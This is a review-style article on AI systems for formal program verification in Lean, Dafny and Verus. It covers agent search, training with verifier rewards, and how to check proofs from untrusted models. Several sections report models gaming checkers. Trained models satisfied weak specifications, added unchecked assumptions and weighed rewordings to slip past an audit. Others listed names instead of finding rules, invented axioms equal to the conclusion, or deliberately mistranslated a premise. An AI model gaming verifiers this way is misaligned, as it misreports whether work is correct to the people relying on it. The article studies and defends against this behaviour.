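The first agent can start others to try different strategies or prove lemmas, and those agents can start more. Each works in a copy of the project and begins with an empty context, the text a model takes as input. An agent may spend dozens of steps on a lemma but return only the finished lemma to the parent agent that started it, so its failed attempts don't fill the parent's context. The parent can use each result without waiting for the other agents. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

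EasyProver handles individual proof steps similarly. A tool tries several tactics at once on the current goal and reports only one that works. In one example from Ganguly and colleagues, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the attempts is about 30,000. A pool of Lean servers with Mathlib already loaded checks the attempts. Loading Mathlib takes tens of seconds, but once it is loaded, a server checks a proof step in about 0.2 seconds.

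An agent trying to finish a proof might change the theorem into something easier. EasyProver prevents this by freezing everything in the file up to and including the theorem statement. Even if the agent reports success, EasyProver accepts a proof only after a separate program, Comparator, confirms that it is complete and uses only permitted axioms.

EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark and all 77 in AlgoVeri, a set of classical algorithms. It also settled 597 of the 600 verification conditions in NTP4VC, which come from real C and Why3 programs. The general and specialized models in NTP4VC's original evaluation had proved at most 3%, even with eight attempts. On CLEVER, EasyProver settled 113 of the 143 tasks that would run in its version of Lean.

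These scores do not show how much the search method contributed. Ganguly and colleagues did not test the method with parts removed, or Fable 5 with only Lean, because each test would require another full run. The scores are also hard to compare with WybeCoder's, since WybeCoder had to write the programs too.

### What a refutation adds

A task counts as settled if EasyProver proves or disproves the theorem. On NTP4VC it produced 588 proofs and nine refutations. If EasyProver couldn't disprove theorems, those nine conditions would look the same as the three it failed to settle, and a user might keep trying to prove them.

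Suppose the summation program's postcondition were s = n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1, the program returns 0 but the formula gives 1, which refutes the theorem that the program is correct. This counterexample shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

WybeCoder uses a stronger form that does assign the fault. It tries to prove that

some x has pre(x), and for all y, post(x, y) is false.

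If at least one permitted input has no acceptable output, no program can meet the specification. Opus's 12 impossible VERINA tasks are of this kind. Gloeckle and colleagues point out that Aristotle had earlier refuted 23 of VERINA's own reference programs while trying to prove them correct. EasyProver's perfect VERINA score therefore means that it reached an answer on every task, not that it proved every program correct.

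### From Rust to Lean

EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in existing benchmarks, so Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS, a harder source of tasks. A model first writes a Rust solution to a LeetCode problem and runs the problem's tests on it. Charon and Aeneas then translate the program into Lean. Finally, a model writes theorem statements about the translated program, and EasyProver tries to prove or disprove them.

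*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how Aeneas translates Rust code into a Lean program with no pointers or memory. This is possible because Rust strictly limits which part of a program may change a value at any moment. An assignment to an array element becomes a function that builds the updated array. For example, to set the first element of [5, 3] to 9, the Lean program reads the 5 and obtains a function that turns any new value x into [x, 3]. Applying that function to 9 gives [9, 3]. Verus users have to add invariants to the Rust source, but Aeneas users don't, because the specifications and proofs stay in Lean.

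A proof about the Lean program applies to the Rust program only if the translation is correct. Ganguly and colleagues check this with differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every stage from the Rust tests through this comparison. Matching outputs are good evidence that the programs agree on the tested inputs, but they do not prove that the programs always agree. Anyone who wants a guarantee about the Rust code has to add the translator to the trusted base, which a Velvet user does not need to do. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) mentions an independent analysis that found mismatches between some Rust programs and their translations by another tool, Hax.

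### Why the translated programs are harder

Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the 11,533 candidate statements that AEGIS produced. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each. It attempted 1,997, proved 1,054 and left the other 943 unresolved. It proved 66.7% of the statements from easy problems and 37.6% of those from hard ones.

Although none of the reported outcomes is a refutation, the 943 open statements may include some false ones, as well as true ones that take more than half an hour to prove. The sample excluded statements that random testing had already refuted and those that the model had written to be false, which should have removed many false statements.

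Many of the statements are modest. The table gives the length in lines of four Rust programs, their translations and their proofs.

| Program | Statement to prove | Rust | Lean translation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshape a matrix | The result is exactly right | 50 | 387 | 366 |
| Sort even and odd positions separately | The program finishes and the output has the input's length | 67 | 281 | 336 |
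| Sort one array in the order given by another | The program finishes without an error | 59 | 293 | 289 |
| Merge sort | The program finishes without an error | 66 | 328 | None found |

Only the first theorem describes the whole result, but the proofs of the others are almost as long. In Aeneas's output, a function can return a value, fail or run forever, and these theorems hold only if it returns a value. Each proof therefore has to show that no array access or addition fails and that every loop ends.

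The merge sort, for inputs of up to 50,000 elements, shows how much detail this takes. The program merges sorted stretches of the array, and one line computes left + 2 × width before checking whether the result is past the end. The sum has to fit in a machine word even if the program discards it. Both left and width are below 50,000 at that point, so the sum is below 150,000 and it fits, but the prover still needs invariants that establish those bounds inside nested loops. It also has to show that each of the eight loops ends, that all indices stay in range and that every update preserves the array's length.

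*AutoSpec* (2026) makes translated programs easier to reason about by replacing selected machine numbers with mathematical ones. This suits proofs about an algorithm's mathematics. However, adding these numbers cannot overflow in Lean even if it can in Rust, so the proofs do not cover overflow errors.

### Automatic or interactive proof

An automatic verifier such as Dafny is a reasonable place to start, because it gives the model quick and specific feedback. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a Dafny program with its invariants, runs the verifier and revises the file, for up to 20 attempts. It produced verified programs for 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. The system had extra attempts as well as feedback, so feedback alone may account for less than the full gain. Its success rate on hard problems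 was only 28%.

Interactive proof is needed when the solver leaves goals unproved, as it often does with facts about counting, divisibility or products. LeetProof sends only those goals to a model, so it doesn't have to choose one method for the whole program. Trying automation first is also usually cheaper. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) switched off the automatic step in their system, CoCo-Prover, on samples of ten problems. Costs rose by 11.5% on CLEVER and 12.4% on VERINA, but fell by 5.8% on AlgoVeri, where automation seldom finished a goal and sometimes split it into useless pieces.

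### One agent or many

WybeCoder's results suggest that a strong model working alone may be enough for a single function. Dividing the work makes more sense in larger projects, because many proofs share definitions and lemmas. CoCo-Prover records which lemmas depend on which others, then chooses whether to use automation, write a direct proof, add a shared lemma or abandon a bad approach. Yao and colleagues compared it with each model's standard coding agent on programs that were already written. *Vero* supplied 43 tasks based on whole software repositories.

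| Model | VERINA, coding agent | VERINA, CoCo-Prover | Vero, coding agent | Vero, CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.3% | 100% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 98.4% | 7.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.2% | 100% | 0% | 14.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini, the gap between CoCo-Prover and the coding agents is far wider on repositories than on single functions. On the 165 VERINA problems that both systems solved with GPT-5.6 Terra, they also cost a similar amount, about 77 cents per problem for the coding agent and 68 cents for CoCo-Prover. The coding agents' results on repositories may partly reflect the models and the spending limit. In *Vero*'s own evaluation, the best configuration solved 27 of the 43 tasks even though it also had to write the code. That evaluation found that the difficulty lay in organizing the work across a repository rather than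 in proving individual facts.

Adding more specialized agents does not always lead to more proofs. *VERITAS* (2026), which describes another Lean prover, reports that removing any one of four components, including its planning agent and its search for relevant facts, changed the number of solved theorems by at most two. An agent that criticizes proposed steps mainly lowered the cost of the search, by 21% to 29%. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the agent that proposes shared lemmas was the most valuable part of CoCo-Prover. Without it, the system solved 27 of 30 problems instead of all 30 and cost 41.6% more.

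### When to change the program

Two correct programs for the same task can need very different proofs. *P³* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) uses the example of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. One program recursively returns the larger of the first number and the maximum of the rest. Its proof follows the same pattern. If the answer for the rest is one of the remaining numbers and no smaller than any of them, one comparison extends both facts to the whole list.

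The other program goes through the list, keeping track of the largest number so far. Its proof needs a more general statement: for any starting value and any list, the result is either the starting value or a number in the list, and is at least as large as all of them. The specification does not mention a starting value, so the prover has to invent this statement, which makes the proof harder to find even though the program is shorter.

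P³ therefore plans the program and the proof together. The model sketches several combinations of program and proof, lists the invariants and lemmas each would need, and chooses the one that looks easiest to prove. Across three benchmarks and four models, P³ solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more of the tasks than the better of two simpler methods. Li and colleagues ran each pairing of model and benchmark only once, but P³ did best in all 12. Planning only the program helped less, so at least part of the gain came from planning the proof in advance.

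Generating several programs and trying to verify all of them is a cruder way to get some of the same benefit. In *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026), a model wrote four programs for each of 73 tasks, one for each combination of recursion or loops with arrays or lists. Why3 verified 84 of the 146 recursive programs and 70 of the 146 with loops. It verified at least one program for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for recursion on arrays, the best single combination.

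When a proof fails, repairing it is often better than starting again. Of the 138 programs that Yu and Martins could not verify, 62 had only one unproved goal left. All 18 programs that LeetProof left unfinished turned out to be correct. Li and colleagues attributed only 4 of 48 failures on VERINA with Claude Opus 4.7 to an inadequate plan. P³ first tries to repair the failed step, and returns to planning only if repeated repairs fail or the proof needs an algorithm, invariant or major lemma missing from the plan. A counterexample to the program is a clearer reason to change the program than a failed proof is.

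A program chosen because it is easy to prove can be slow. One task in P³'s tests was to delete a value from a red-black tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced. An attempt to delete the value in place reached 6,344 lines without a complete proof. P³ instead wrote a program that rebuilds the tree from the remaining values, and finished in 1,105 lines, but rebuilding a large tree takes much longer than an ordinary deletion.

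Breen and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran their verified Dafny programs on the original competition tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the delay came from converting Dafny to Python, and the rest came from slow algorithms, which the specifications did not rule out.

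Users who care about speed should therefore state the required algorithm or running time before the model starts, as Li and colleagues did in their tests. They should also check it separately, because an ordinary proof of correctness does not cover it. If the fast program is hard to verify directly, they can first prove it equivalent to a simpler one, as Velvet's developers did for sparse matrices.

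## Training a model with the verifier as its reward

EasyProver and LeetProof use existing language models without training them further. A verifier can also help train a model, because it can check thousands of attempts without human help, and the results can be used to select which ones the model learns from. The risk is that training reinforces any program the verifier accepts, including useless ones that meet weak specifications.

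### Imitation, expert iteration and reinforcement learning

The simplest method is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a task with a finished proof, and training makes each token of that proof more likely. This requires many examples, but verified programs are scarce. For *Re:Form* (2025), the Veri-Code team at Shanghai AI Laboratory searched the internet for Dafny programs and had only about 1,200 left after cleaning.

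In expert iteration, the model produces its own training examples. It attempts many tasks, the verifier checks the attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on those that pass. The improved model then tries again and may solve tasks it failed before. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) does this with Verus and also generates new specifications to give the model more tasks. *ANCORA* (2026), a similar project, used 16,635 verified examples from earlier rounds in its third round of training.

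Reinforcement learning trains the model on failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas expert iteration discards the failures. It turns the verifier's answer into a number, the reward, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method came to program verification from mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, names DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as early systems that learned from a proof checker. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

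### What a group of attempts teaches

A score means little until we know how hard the task was. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the work below, therefore compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. The two that verify get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

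If none of the eight attempts verifies, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid 0/0.) The model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt lacked only a single invariant and another did not compile. The same happens when all eight verify.

Tan gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, it is

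1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 90% when p is 0.25 but only 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns mostly from tasks it can already solve some of the time.

### Specification hacking

In the first experiment, Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 618 Dafny tasks. Each task had a prose description, a specification and an empty method to fill in. An attempt earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Any attempt that changed the precondition or postcondition, or used a command that makes Dafny skip the proof, also earned 0.

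On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, then fell to 53.9% by the end of the run. These figures include partial credit for compiling, so the pass rate at the peak must have been between 53.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many of the failed programs compiled.

Part of the gain came from specification hacking, in which a model satisfies a weak specification without doing the intended task. In one problem, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only a non-negative result. The trained model returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. In another, about the area left on a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called it. Unlike the first program, this one gives the right result, but rewarding it does not teach the model to devise an algorithm or prove anything about one.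 WybeCoder's rule against copying functions from a specification is meant to prevent the same shortcut.

Tan found these cases by reading the model's answers, logged during training, to five held-out tasks. They show how a model can earn the reward, but five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came this way.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan then took a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 score each from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, how well the specification matched the prose, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored at least 1 for difficulty and at least 2 for matching the prose, and whose specifications gave away little or none of the solution. These included only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the first experiment's problems.

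The filter depends on one model's reading of each specification, and the experiment in *Verus-SpecGym* showed that models often miss errors of this kind. Testing for other acceptable outputs, as LeetProof does, would have exposed the error in the cowbell specification. Tan deliberately allowed some leakage, so a model could still find part of a solution in some of the remaining specifications.

Filtering made the reward more meaningful but harder to get. When Tan repeated the single-attempt training on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%.

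The next experiment used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and allowed four attempts per task. After a failure, the model received its last program and Dafny's error messages. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75ᵗ⁻¹, which is 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 for the four attempts. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after it.

The thesis's abstract reports this as a rise in the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt. The fair starting point is 5.4%. The model also learned little about repairing a failed proof. In the held-out logs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In the training logs, more than half of the runs that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. Some of the improvement came from better formatting, since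 the share of replies that broke the required output format fell from about 70% to 1–2%.

### Partial credit for partial proofs

A fixed 0.1 for any program that compiles can't distinguish a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, instead base the reward on the list of conditions that the verifier could not prove. They sort the conditions into categories, such as postconditions, loop invariants and safety checks like array bounds. If r_c is the share of category c that an attempt proves and w_c is the category's weight, then

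partial score = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c).

When the model has to write the whole program, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks 0.5. In a task with only these two categories, an attempt that proves all the safety checks and one of two postconditions scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or 0.67. An attempt that proves only the safety checks scores 0.33. A pass-or-fail reward would give both attempts 0, but with this reward the model can learn from the difference. Ma and colleagues count the conditions before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones, such as the invariant "true".

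A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that assume something instead of proving it. Its result overrides the verifier's:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully verified, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, with the specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
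| Assumes something it should prove | −2 or lower |

The penalty for assumptions is large because of what models did in training. In one run, the model found that a specification was impossible to meet and added an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier reported everything as proved. The audit penalized this, and on its next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. This could work, because the audit detects only the commands on a fixed list.

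Ma and colleagues compared training methods on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of held-out Dafny tasks the model solved.

| Training | Adding a proof to a finished program | Writing the program and its proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Partial credit with audit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

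Training the model by imitation left it worse than no training. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a finished proof does not show how to fix a failing one, and the test allowed up to 20 turns of checking and revising. Partial credit made a big difference only when the model also had to write the program. A second model, trained only to write proofs and then frozen, contributed 4.8 points of the 93.5% on that task.

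The scores for trained models are probably a little high, because Ma and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the fewer than 130 held-out tasks. They did this for every method, so it does not explain the gap of more than 20 points between partial credit and pass-or-fail.

The audit also protects only the specification it receives, even if that specification is weak, so it would not have stopped the model from returning 0 for the cowbell problem.

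### Rewarding stronger specifications

Weak specifications are an even greater problem when the model writes them itself. In *Re:Form*, the model adds the precondition, postcondition and invariants to a Dafny program. The team first rewarded it for code that compiled and verified. A larger share of programs then verified, but the specifications got worse because the model left out clauses that were hard to prove.

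The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks two implications:

- The reference precondition implies the model's precondition, so the model has not excluded any inputs.
- For inputs that the reference allows, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition, so the model promises at least as much.

For the summation program, the reference precondition is n ≥ 0 and the reference postcondition is s = n(n − 1)/2. The postcondition s ≥ 0 would verify, but it earns no extra reward because it does not imply the formula. The precondition n ≥ 1 fails as well, because n ≥ 0 does not imply it. A postcondition that is always false would imply the formula, since it implies everything, but the program could not be verified against it.

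With the extra reward, slightly fewer programs passed verification, but the quality of the specifications stopped falling. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, then verified 14.0% of 300 programs assembled from several functions, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone. For about 8% of programs, at least one of 128 attempts after reinforcement learning contained a meaningful postcondition that the team classed as novel.

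The method depends on the quality of its references. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the team kept those that Dafny could verify, which can include weak ones. When a reference is weak, a weak specification can earn the reward. The specifications also describe what the code does, including any bugs. *SpecRL* (2026) discourages weak specifications in another way, by using tests to reward complete ones.

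### Learning to split a goal into lemmas

Long proofs often depend on finding the right lemmas. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this in Lean. A proposed set of lemmas scores zero unless Lean accepts the model's proof that together they imply the goal, and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. Without the random testing, the model could propose a false lemma from which the goal follows easily.

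The rest of the score measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. Li and colleagues define the difficulty d of a statement as the number of logical and program operators in it. For a goal G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the score is

S = 1 − D/d(G), where D = T × log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T)),

or zero if that is negative. D is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma, and T controls how much the others count. In the paper's example, a program finds the one number in a list that has no duplicate. The goal has difficulty 18, and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54. Restating the goal as a single lemma would score zero.

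Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 281,000 examples of splitting goals and 151,000 of proving lemmas, all from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reinforcement learning with the score above as the reward then improved the splitting. For proving lemmas, they used a method closer to expert iteration, training the model on successful proofs and bringing in a stronger model when it failed. Lemmas from successful splits became new training problems.

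Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, while the best other system tested proved 23.8%. The comparison is uneven because Goedel-Code-Prover could search and revise for many rounds, while most of the others wrote whole proofs in one go.

Little of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On VERINA, with equal budgets, it improved the model trained by imitation by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one training run. The search procedure mattered more, raising the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with no training for this task, from 20.1% to 44.9%.

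### How often models game a checker

Models sometimes cheat without any training on a verifier. Before Ma and colleagues trained their models on Dafny, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. After training, almost none of the largest model's submissions failed. Penalties can therefore remove the kinds of cheating that an audit recognizes.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that models can exploit. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

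To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again. Renaming breaks an answer that lists the old names but not one that states a real rule. The table shows how many answers to 1,000 tasks passed the original check but failed the renamed one. OpenAI has not published full details of its training, so the entries for its models in the middle column are the researchers' assumptions.

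| Model | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Yes | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Yes | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes, for longer | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 | No | 0 |

Models took most of their shortcuts on the hardest tasks. Some shortcuts were written to look like rules, such as one that defined an eastbound train as any train with at least one of several named cars. The results suggest a link between shortcuts and reinforcement learning, but OLMo-3 32B was trained with reinforcement learning and took no shortcuts.

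Helff and colleagues got better evidence of the cause from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original checker and one with the renamed check. With the original checker, the two measures of success began to diverge after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that training with a flawed checker can cause a model to exploit the flaw.

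Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for gaming in Lean and found much less. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or disprove the theorem. Lean accepts any axiom it is given, so a model could reach any answer by adding an axiom that implies it.

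Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic gaming when the models did everything in one pass. They told the models which answer to prove, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Among 124 wrong answers that came with a valid proof, a judge model rated the translation as faithful in 95.

Problems appeared when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages and told the models not to change the axioms after the first. GPT-5 invented new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after a proof attempt failed. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that someone had won at a certain place, and the conclusion to be tested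 was that they had won at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that translating the premise as a win at the event would make the theorem trivial, and then translated it that way.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both tested GPT-5, which rarely gamed the train checker either. Most of the shortcuts there came from smaller related models. The tasks also created different incentives, because the train puzzles always required a rule, whereas the logic problems let a model answer "uncertain" or report failure. Only Helff and colleagues trained models against a flawed checker, so the study of logic problems cannot show what such training would do in Lean.

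The detection methods also differ. Renaming the trains reliably exposes lists of names, whereas Kim and colleagues relied on wrong answers, contradictory proofs, changes between stages and a judge model, so a mistranslation that led to the right answer could easily go undetected. Their judge missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Their result is therefore good evidence that blatant gaming was rare, but weaker evidence that the translations were faithful.

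In program verification, an invented axiom is easier to catch than a mistranslated premise, because software can compare the file before and after the proof. A mistranslated premise is like a wrong specification, and nothing in the proof will reveal it. It is therefore safer to fix and test the specification before rewarding a model for meeting it.

### Whether special training is still worthwhile

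Off-the-shelf models have caught up with most specially trained ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of the Dafny tasks that required both a program and a proof, and their trained model solved 93.5%. When the program was given and only the proof was missing, Claude solved 95.4% and the trained model 76.7%. Gloeckle and colleagues tested a specially trained DeepSeek prover with 7 billion parameters on VERINA. It solved 20.0% of the tasks, less than a third of GPT-5's rate, although GPT-5 had a far larger budget. EasyProver, which also uses an off-the-shelf model, later settled every VERINA task.

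General models can handle expert material as well. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a general coding agent that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. Those proofs are public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. But Aria also proved 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the library's Lean version.

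Special training still makes sense for a small model that has to run cheaply or on private machines. It can also help with an unusual kind of task. Ma and colleagues' model solved all 109 held-out tasks in a benchmark based on real Python projects, up from 56.3% before training. Opus 4.7 solved 97.3%. Each main training run took roughly a week on 32 GPUs. The skill transferred only partly to programs in Verus, which the model had not trained on. Its success rate there doubled but reached only 36.6%.

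For most other users, a strong general model with a good search procedure is the better choice, but it does not avoid gaming. Tan describes reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as central to how developers now train reasoning models, so an off-the-shelf model may have learned shortcuts from checkers its users have never seen.

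## Checking a proof from an untrusted model

A check on a model's proof has to work whatever shortcuts the model may have learned. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide to this task, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof and the tactics it uses may contain mistakes, but the proof has no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious proof has code that misleads the reader, exploits a bug or compromises the computer. The guide treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious.

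This rule applies whatever the model's intentions, since a model trained to get proofs accepted can learn a trick by trial and error. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper were false and relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes treated the goal as finished and gave no warning.

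Deliberate attacks seem to be rare so far. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in *Riemann con leche* in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between a formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer. Both expect models to try to cheat, but they disagree about whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Lean's strictest check and then take experts at least 48 hours to expose.

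### Compiling the file

Suppose a user asks a model to prove that this Lean version of the summation program is correct:

```
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + n

theorem sumTo_correct (n : Nat) :
    sumTo n = n * (n - 1) / 2 := sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles a file containing `sorry` with a warning. The model then returns a file with a proof in place of `sorry`.

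The weakest check is to compile that file. If it compiles without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem as the file now states it, and Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark. This check catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics.

However, the theorem may depend on an unfinished lemma in another file or on an extra axiom, or it may no longer be the theorem the user wrote. For example, the model might have added the condition n ≤ 1. Both sides of the equation would then be 0, so the theorem would hold even for a program that always returns 0. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs and argues that compilation alone is unsuitable for much AI-generated work, because Lean lets a file define its own notation, tactics and axioms.

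Compiling is also risky, because a Lean file can run its own code during compilation, and that code can change other files on the computer. The reviewer should therefore compile an untrusted file only in an isolated environment without network access. Opening the file in a Lean editor outside that environment carries the same risk, because the editor compiles it too.

### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Three of them are a standard part of Lean's logic, and the guide describes them as benign:

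- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type that has at least one, without a method for finding it.

Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished. The false DeepSeek proofs would have failed this check, because the bug had filled the gaps with `sorry`. Other unfamiliar names are usually axioms that the file's author added, like those GPT-5 invented in the logic problems from Kim and colleagues. A theorem that depends on such an axiom is only as reliable as the axiom.

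### Native evaluation and Fermat's Last Theorem

Some proofs require a long calculation. To prove by calculation that `sumTo` returns 499,999,500,000 for n = 1,000,000, the kernel would have to work through the recursive definition step by step. Native evaluation is faster. Lean compiles the program, runs it and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom.

The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler. Libraries can also supply faster code for a function, and the user has to trust that this code always gives the same result as the function's logical definition.

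In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found a case where the results differed. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For one extreme input, its logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while native evaluation could prove that it was not. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, the firm used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem (xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2), and Lean's editor displayed the usual blue check marks.

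The kernel had received the false result as an axiom, so it was not at fault. `#print axioms` exposed the problem by listing a fourth axiom whose name included the tactic's name, `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the bug in about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

Native evaluation used to appear in the list as two general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each native computation would get its own axiom. A script that rejects only the old names would have let the Fermat proof through. It is safer to accept only the three standard axioms, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) do in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems.

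That rule also excludes some legitimate proofs. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width machine integers, uses native evaluation, and the guide describes such uses as generally trustworthy. But outside checkers can't recheck these proofs because they lack access to Lean's compiler. A user who wants a full recheck has to ask the model for a proof without native evaluation.

### Replaying the compiled proof

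`#print axioms` runs in the same Lean session as the untrusted file, so code in the file can interfere with the result. Voss mentions a 2023 demonstration in which a Lean user proved a contradiction without leaving a trace in the axiom list.

A tool called lean4checker takes the compiled proofs that Lean has saved to disk and runs them through the kernel again in a fresh process. It catches theorems added without a kernel check, as well as bugs in how Lean keeps track of what the kernel has accepted.

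Replay does not help if the untrusted code has already tampered with the computer, and a sophisticated attacker could corrupt the saved files in a way that makes the tool give a wrong result. Replay also establishes only that the theorem in the file has a valid proof, so the version of `sumTo_correct` with the extra condition n ≤ 1 would pass.

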